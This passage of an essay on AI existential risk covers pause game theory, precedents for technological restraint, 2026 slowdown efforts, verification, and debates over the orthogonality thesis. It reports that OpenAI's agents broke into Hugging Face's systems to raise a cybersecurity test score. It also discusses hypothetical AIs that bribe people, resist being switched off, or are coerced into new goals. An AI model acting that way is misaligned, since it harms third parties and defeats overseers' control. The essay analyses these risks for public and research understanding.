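The argument for existential risk requires only that development will not stop before somebody releases a system that can do irreversible damage and whose goals nobody can check. Researchers could avoid the danger with a temporary halt if they used it to learn how to check a system's goals, but even a permanent ban would come too late if governments agreed to it a year after the release.

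People disagree about how long a halt would have to last. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that many years are necessary, and writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland's estimate concerns superintelligence, though, and human-level systems might take less time to make safe.

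In either case, governments would have to act faster than they usually do. Legislatures often spend four years on a single law. In that time, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI went from barely producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI developers.

### The pause game

Game theory can show why two developers might both keep going when both would prefer to stop. Suppose developers A and B must each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

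| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a developer who is certain that the other will pause still gains by racing. Players who expect to meet many times can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing cheats, but the threat of punishment does not deter cheating if the first player to cheat wins permanently.

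Now suppose that a rushed system could harm its maker along with everyone else, which lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A now does better by pausing if B pauses, since 3 is more than 2.5, but still does better by racing if B races. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a joint pause and a joint race, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

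The developers must trust each other a good deal to reach the better outcome. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from pausing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so pausing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is no more likely to pause than to race will therefore race, even though both know that a joint pause would be best for them.

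The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter. People disagree about pausing partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A chief executive who thinks the company's own system is safe would keep the 4, while one who thinks the system might kill its maker would replace it with something closer to 2.5. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore change what it is rational to do, even if everyone remains just as selfish.

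*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) develops this reply at length. It rejects the view that a powerful country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The paper illustrates that view with a prisoner's dilemma that has the same order of payoffs. The view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it alone would let a country dominate all others, that national security depends on who does so, and that some rival is racing or will race.

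They first grant all of this for the sake of argument, and claim that racing would still endanger the likely winner. A country that rushes is more likely to lose control of its own systems, and its rivals might start a war to stop it from winning. They then question whether the winner could dominate everybody else, and whether the rival is bound to race. Dung thus holds that somebody will probably build dangerous AI and that racing to build it is in nobody's interest. These views are compatible because people often act against their own interest, especially when they misjudge each other.

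Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. Racing is also the best reply to racing in the second game. They answer that no country can be certain that its rival will race, and that a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. A country that announces a race makes its rival more likely to race.

### When a larger catastrophe is no deterrent

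It seems natural to expect that a large enough danger would make both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes conditions under which it would not. Two players are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first or let the other do so. Let *V* be the value of a working system, π the probability that the system is safe, *D* the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deployment, and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

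- for the leader, (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines because the disaster would hit both players whoever caused it. The term therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), a threshold that doesn't depend on *D*.

*D* does affect whether deployment is worthwhile at all. The leader expects to come out ahead only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a player deploys while expecting to lose by it. For example, suppose that the system has an 80% chance of being safe, is worth 25 and costs 10 to deploy, and that the follower gets nothing:

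| Loss in a catastrophe | Leader expects | Follower expects | Leading beats following above | Deployment is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −20 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | −30 | −40 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

Doubling the loss makes both players worse off, but leading is still better than following by exactly 10. Doubling the loss also widens the suicide region, which now runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to strike first.

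If a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger potential catastrophe gives it more reason to deploy. Suppose the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe. With a loss of 100, following now yields −30, so the advantage of leading grows from 10 to 20. With a loss of 200, the advantage is 30. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites several heads of AI companies who have justified their participation in roughly these terms.

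The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, most importantly that the rival will deploy anyway. The model therefore describes what happens once neither side expects the other to hold back. It compares only leading with following, although in the example both players would be better off if neither deployed, since they would then lose nothing. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reaches a different result. In that model, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The pause game with a payoff of 2.5 works the same way.

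The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. If the rival's system were safer, a larger catastrophe would be a reason to let the rival go first. If two rushed deployments were more dangerous than one, a larger catastrophe would also be a reason not to add a second.

Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, because AGI would give its owner dominance over all rivals. This is plausible for superintelligence but much less so for human-level AI, which several companies might well reach within months of each other. In the example with a loss of 100, a follower guaranteed 40% of the value would have no reason to hurry. The threshold for leading would rise to 62.5, and the suicide region would disappear. Investors who value two rival companies at more than a trillion dollars each do not seem to expect one winner to take everything. An argument without superintelligence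 therefore can't rely much on this model and has to rest on the pause game, in which a joint race is likely but not inevitable.

### Technologies that people declined

In December 2022 Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had noticed that people who believed AI might kill everyone seldom considered building it more slowly, and assumed that economic forces made progress unstoppable. Grace replied that people often decline to pursue valuable technologies, and listed examples from medicine, energy and genetics. American regulators, for instance, blocked trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, while the bacterium killed around half a million people a year worldwide.

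Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race. A country that wins an ordinary arms race is safer than one that loses, but if winning means being the first to build something that kills its builder, a country has little reason to want to win. AI Impacts later collected more cases of technologies that people held back from despite incentives to pursue them, including nuclear power and geoengineering. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) takes a similar view of inevitability, writing that technologies follow the money but that regulation helps determine where the money is.

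Past refusals to develop technologies show that restraint is possible, but a technology can still be developed even if only one country goes ahead. Three cases show in more detail what makes restraint last.

Scientists have known how to clone mammals since 1996, when a Scottish team produced Dolly the sheep after 277 attempts. A Chinese team cloned monkeys by the same method two decades later. Yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, although the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is not binding. There has been little pressure to break these bans. Early attempts would probably produce many miscarriages and sick children, and most infertile couples have better options. A country also loses nothing by abstaining while others go ahead, so it doesn't need to trust them to abstain too.

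The recombinant-DNA moratorium paused research that scientists very much wanted to do. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting microbes might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that became stricter as the hazard increased. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and scientists had to publish their experiments to get credit for them. Hardly any industry existed yet that could lose money. The pause also lasted only about seven months and had a specific purpose, to decide how to contain the organisms. It is a good precedent for stopping long enough to agree on precautions, but it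 did not prevent the technology, and Genentech, which soon used bacteria to make human insulin, opened in 1976.

Restraint on biological weapons was one-sided. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly hidden in a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The full extent of the programme emerged only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility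 for the outbreak in 1992.

A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory, so the Soviet government could cheat for almost twenty years at little risk. The treaty still had some value. Most countries kept to it, and the United States could renounce these weapons without relying on Soviet honesty because it could defend itself by other means.

Demand makes AI harder to stop than the technologies in these cases. AI already earns its makers tens of billions of dollars a year, which was not true of any product that people have declined to make, and governments expect it to strengthen their armies. But at least the largest models are hard to build in secret, because training them takes enormous data centres. And as with DNA research in 1974, some of the people doing the work are now asking for restraint.

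### Attempts to slow down

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a new AI company four months later. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

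In October 2025, the same institute organised a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. No government imposed one. Such a ban could still permit AI of human ability, so it might not prevent the dangers that the more modest argument describes.

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, had signed a letter asking the US government to slow the industry down, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Critics called the signatories naive about China and said they were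 asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. The incident slowed OpenAI, though only briefly, whereas Tan's model implies that such warning shots will not slow a race, since the prize for winning remains. The incident was also one of two reasons that Amodei gave in September for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

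In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and companies would together limit the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. At the end of the month, six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. In Basu's summary, the companies agreed to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

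In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would, among other things, limit how soon a company could use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees towards safety-related projects. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

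A six-week pause in pretraining is a substantial concession for Anthropic when companies are a few months apart, but it may give the world very little extra time. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay in dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, as does everyone else's research.

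The forecasters expect longer delays from restrictions on using new models for research. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians of very wide distributions, from a model that assumes an intelligence explosion is coming, but they show that the length of the delay depends heavily on which activity stops. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who wants a complete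 halt, compares the plan to driving towards a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, after recently falling below their initial offering price, according to Reuters figures cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will accept delays, and a six-week delay may have cost too little revenue to worry them.

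Governments have so far been more willing to propose rules for AI development than a halt. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would commit countries to AI that people can control and correct, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and protection against misuse. It would not require developers to stop. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to the compact.

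These efforts suggest that some people in the industry can consider restraint. In three years, a pause went from a petition by outsiders to a partial, voluntary step by a leading company. But every step so far has been short, narrow or unenforceable, which largely fits the premise that AI development is unlikely to stop. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. No government has adopted this plan.

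### Brakes that nobody chose for safety

Development could also slow because developers run short of chips or money. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it began to require licences for chips in data centres elsewhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to this computing power. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls further, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

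Chip controls slow only some developers. They might still help to bring about a pause, because an American company with a longer lead over China could wait without falling behind. But the company might use its lead to go faster instead, and the controls give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that other countries can't restrict. China may also be less willing to discuss a joint pause if it believes the United States is trying to cripple it. However, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

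All AI developers are limited by the financing available. Shares linked to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value in two months. Investors worried about returns on AI spending, among other things. A long slump would make data centres harder to finance and could delay the largest training runs by years.

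A slump would be less likely to end development. Internet companies lost most of their market value between 2000 and 2002, but people kept building the internet. The leading AI companies now have large revenues, and Karpf notes that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters. Governments that regard AI as strategically important might also support them. A slump would also not reserve the time gained for safety work, as an agreed pause could.

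### What verification would require

A joint pause would work only if each side could tell whether the other had stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, though with few details. The best known of these, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, worked for decades. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites to verify this. An AI pause would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count missiles and watch them being cut up, while an AI model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes.

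Inspectors would do better to count chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and data centres that hold many of them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run agents that do AI research, so an agreement would have to say which of these it prohibits, and inspectors would need some way to tell them apart. The definition matters because a pause in pretraining alone lets most research continue, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. Researchers might also find methods that need less computing power, which would make a limit on chips less effective over time.

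Some of the evidence of whether companies have slowed down exists only inside them. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than occasional decisions by single companies. Invited evaluators can work only where the company lets them, and a government running a secret project would not invite any.

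Even imperfect verification would be useful. In the pause game with a payoff of 2.5, a developer needs to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will pause, because the payoff for pausing alone is only 1. If inspectors would catch a cheat early enough for the honest side to resume work with little lost, and this raised the payoff for pausing alone to 1.8, the honest side would need to be only about 29% confident. Early detection would also reduce what a cheat could gain, which could turn even the original prisoner's dilemma into a game where a joint pause is stable.

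Tan expects monitoring to work best while both sides are far from a decisive system, because each can see that it has time. As one side gets close, the same information might alarm the other into deploying an unsafe system first, so Tan recommends combining inspection with an agreement to share the gains. Inspectors would also have to detect a violation, and governments respond to it, before the cheating side finished its system. Because the leading developers are only months apart, inspectors and governments could have just a few weeks to do this.

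## Why intelligence does not guarantee human values

If the third premise is true, we cannot assume that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would know better than to do so. People often make this assumption when they hear that AI might be dangerous.

The idea behind the premise goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that people can use reason to work out what is true and what will lead to what, but that reason can't move them to act unless they also want something. Learning that a bridge is about to collapse keeps people off it only if they would rather not fall. Hume concluded that someone who preferred the end of the world to a scratched finger would not be reasoning badly.

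Bostrom (2012) applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name refers to the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a step towards something else. A brilliant machine could in principle have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

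The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), counts an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this definition, a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. A machine can have a goal of this kind without having feelings.

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. An intelligent system whose goal is to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent could barely function if it had to consult a goal that takes twenty years to read. Armstrong therefore calls the thesis false if taken literally and defends a version that excludes such goals. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, because a strong enough desire could still override those beliefs, or a very intelligent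 agent might never acquire them.

### One planner, two destinations

Suppose an ambulance crew and a burglar use the same route-planning program, the crew to reach a hospital and the burglar to reach an empty house. The program works outwards from the vehicle's position, recording the fastest way to each junction in order of travel time. The destination only determines when the search ends. A better map or live traffic data would get both drivers to their destinations sooner, but it would not send the burglar to the hospital.

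The same skill can even serve opposite goals. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company described changing the scoring in their drug-design software so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. They didn't need to make the software any more or less capable. Within six hours, it had generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known nerve agents.

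Both programs store the goal separately, so a user can replace it. Armstrong accepts that many designs, including neural networks and human brains, do not store goals this way, so the thesis needs a further argument for them. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal *G* must believe that a society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build an efficient system with goal *G* would fail. They must also believe that no training by reward could produce such a system, and that the society could not pursue *G* effectively itself, even if something powerful threatened to destroy it for failing to do so. Armstrong finds all of this very hard to accept.

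People under threat work skilfully towards goals they don't share, but their final goal is still to survive. So this part of Armstrong's argument shows that intelligence can serve almost any goal. That is slightly weaker than showing that an intelligent agent can hold almost any goal for its own sake, though the difference may not matter much to anyone the agent harms.

Armstrong claims that if people can build human-level AI at all, there is very little limit on the final goals it could have. He starts with human goals. If even one person has ever had a goal, he sees no reason why a human-level AI could not have it too, since in the extreme case the AI could be a digital copy of that person's brain.

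### Possible, likely or trained

Discussions of the thesis often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- A capable system with terrible goals could exist.
- Developers are likely to build one.
- Present training methods tend to produce such systems.

The arguments so far support only the first claim. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the claim about possibility and then talking as if they had established one about likelihood. Its author polled readers about what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but they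 suggest that the wording confuses people.

The confusion can lead to a bad argument for near-certain doom, which says that a capable AI will almost certainly have a goal incompatible with human survival because almost all possible goals are. This would follow if developers picked goals at random, but they don't. Most bridges stand, even though most possible arrangements of steel and concrete would fall down, because engineers don't pick arrangements at random.

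The claim about possibility still matters, because it means that developers have to get a system's goals right separately from its abilities. Armstrong draws the same lesson and says that the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers. An argument for existential risk also requires that developers will probably get the goals wrong in a system capable enough to pose such a risk, and release it anyway.

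There are reasons to expect developers to succeed in giving AI systems human values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that software engineers overwhelmingly want not to wipe out the world, which might outweigh a good deal of technical difficulty. A system may also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system able to serve every goal equally well would take far too many resources to build, because specialised systems can exploit patterns that recur in their own tasks. If so, goals and abilities would tend to develop together, but the abilities that companies pay for might develop alongside goals that nobody would choose.

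Bostrom expected in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is a sensible guess about programs whose goals somebody has to write in code, but it fits language models badly. Their training begins with human writing, so they learn a great deal about human values before anyone gives them a task.

### Aaronson's practical version

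In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips, just as some brilliant and learned people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals rarely diverge that far unless something has caused them to. He therefore rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in which the angle between intelligence and goals is large but less than a right angle, so more intelligence tends to bring somewhat better goals.

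Aaronson's main reason is his belief in education. If the practical version were true, teaching people would make them better at getting what they want without improving what they want, so it would be best to keep anyone with different values ignorant. Aaronson thinks that education has improved people's goals by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery.

Even if Aaronson is right about education, its effect on people may be weak evidence about machines. Most people already dislike cruelty, so learning how slaves live gives them a reason to oppose slavery. Someone who doesn't mind cruelty can learn the same facts and still not oppose it. Education may therefore improve people by showing them what follows from values they already hold, in which case it would not improve a system that lacks those values.

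Training on human writing might give an AI human values. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a competition on AI risk, interprets Aaronson's version as being about systems that learn from what people have written, and proposes a test. The test is whether an AI trained on the internet, where people adore cats, would sacrifice countless cats for a negligible gain in its goal if nobody had told it to spare them. If it spared them, it would have picked up a human value that no one deliberately gave it.

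The essay also warns that a more human-like mind might be worse in one respect, because people sometimes want to torture others, while a system that wanted only paperclips would not. It compares two hypothetical minds. A random artificial mind has a 99% chance of causing human extinction and a 1% chance of making humanity prosper. A trained mind has a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of causing suffering. The essay finds it uncertain which is preferable. On these invented figures, the trained mind is one-eleventh as likely to cause extinction, so the random mind could be preferable only if the suffering were worse than extinction.

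Aaronson has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he favours governments taking a more cautious approach to AI, but still does not know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect catastrophe, concede in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that one experiment on trained models is mildly good news, because it suggests that good habits may occur together.

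### Moral truth and the motive to follow it

Some philosophers would go further than Aaronson and say that a sufficiently rational agent could not keep a monstrous goal. Anyone who understands arithmetic well enough has to accept that seven is prime, whatever they would like to be true. Moral realists hold that moral truths are also independent of anyone's opinion. If reasoning can discover these truths, better reasoners should get closer to them, whether human or machine. Seeing that an act is wrong also seems to involve some reluctance to do it. If a man agrees that torture is wrong but feels no reluctance to torture, it is natural to doubt that he has understood what he said.

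The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued, without relying on human feelings, that every agent must accept other agents' claim to freedom and well-being. He reasoned that an agent needs both to pursue anything, so it must claim them for itself. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it can't consistently deny the same claim to other agents.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the objection requires an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and, having learned it, will act on. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and agrees that it would defeat much of the case for orthogonality if it were true.

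Parts of it are popular among philosophers. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motive to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

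Gewirth's argument has a gap where the agent moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player needs her queen but doesn't think her opponent is obliged to spare it. Similarly, an agent could want its own freedom without believing that anyone has a right to freedom, and it would then have no claim to extend to others.

Bostrom answers the general objection by distinguishing intelligence from a richer idea of rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and would use those skills to act on his preference. Similarly, an AI might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral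 truths fully and still be formidable.

Dung's reply grants the realist more by supposing that internalism is true in its strongest form. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. They say that such a professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, and is perhaps using "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. So if a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

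A moral realist could answer that such a machine would lack some knowledge and so would not be superintelligent. That may be true by definition, but it doesn't stop anyone from building the machine. It also does little to show that human-level AI would be safe. The objection concerns agents rational enough to see moral truth clearly, and many people who run companies or write software are evidently not that rational. To rule out a dangerous human-level AI, the realist would have to say that ordinary human intelligence is enough to see moral truth clearly.

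Even an AI that obeyed the true morality would not necessarily be safe for people. Häggström recalls a case that Bostrom discussed in 2014, in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains do this inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would replace them with something more efficient. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and humanity would keep the Milky Way.

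### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different difficulty in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They take the standard argument to have two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first, covering the whole range of human abilities and more, and instrumental intelligence in the second, the skill of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

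They argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't help. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can question their goals and sometimes change them, and an AI that exceeded people at everything should be able to do the same. If both refer to purely instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. A Go program can play better than any human and remain harmless, because it deals only with the board.

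Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win a war. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, the program would have to consider the world outside the game. Writers on AI risk suppose that it could work out that a bribe would help it win, or that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

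Häggström replies that the program could consider all of them. A clever agent can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and will reject the idea because it is clever. If "important" means "helpful for winning at Go", then nothing is more important than winning. If it means something else, such as "helpful for reducing suffering", the program may well agree that other things are more important and carry on as before, because reducing suffering isn't its goal.

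Häggström argues that an agent deciding whether to change its goal can judge the alternatives only by its present goal. An AI that wanted paperclips would consider whether switching to protecting ecosystems would lead to more paperclips, and it almost never would. Häggström describes one exception, in which a far more powerful AI reads the first AI's code and offers to create and maintain a mountain of paperclips if the first AI adopts the new goal. If the first AI refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. Adopting the new goal would then lead to more paperclips than keeping the old one.

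*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to separate two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, while in the weak version this need only be possible in some environment. If only the weak version is true, people may be able to create conditions in which a bad goal doesn't last. But the offer works only because the stronger AI can see whether the weaker one has really changed its goals, and developers can't yet read a neural network's goals in that way.

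Häggström's reply works well for an agent with a single clear goal, though he admits that it is partly circular, since it assumes that agents can have stable final goals of this kind. The reply is less convincing for an agent with mixed goals. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, and a trained network could easily end up with conflicting goals. People sometimes fast to death for a cause, which counts against Dung's suggestion that people's true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, that nobody reasons themselves out of.

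Reflection could therefore change a machine's goals, but not necessarily for the better. Someone torn between loyalty to a friend and honesty towards a stranger may think hard and settle on either. Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that there may be a limited number of goals a reflective agent could settle on, more than one but far fewer than all imaginable goals. Developers would then need to start a system close enough to a good goal for it to settle there. Bales and colleagues note that history offers vivid examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

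Müller and Cannon's criticism is much weaker against an argument that does not rely on superintelligence. They accept that the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence. They write that the main issue would then be highly capable instrumental AI that does significant damage because people design or use it badly, and they acknowledge that this may be a catastrophic risk. The modest argument can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Its defenders then have to show that instrumental skill at about human level is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is the step that Thorstad found missing.

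### What clever people show

Human beings are the obvious test for AI of human ability, and their record is mixed. Armstrong lists scientists whose conduct ranged from the humanitarian (Charles Darwin) to the vindictive (Isaac Newton). Some intelligent people have done much worse. Philipp Lenard won a Nobel Prize in physics and became a prominent Nazi. Shirō Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, ran a programme of lethal experiments on prisoners. Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, later sent bombs through the post. Such people were not always isolated. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates.

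Aaronson draws a different lesson from the same period. He calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, and says that the more moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people. He thinks most of the academics who supported the Nazis were second-rate and resented better colleagues. But the German government dismissed Jewish academics from 1933 onwards, and several of the physicists on Aaronson's list of Allied scientists had fled Nazi Germany or its allies. Persecution therefore explains their choice of side at least as much as their intelligence does.

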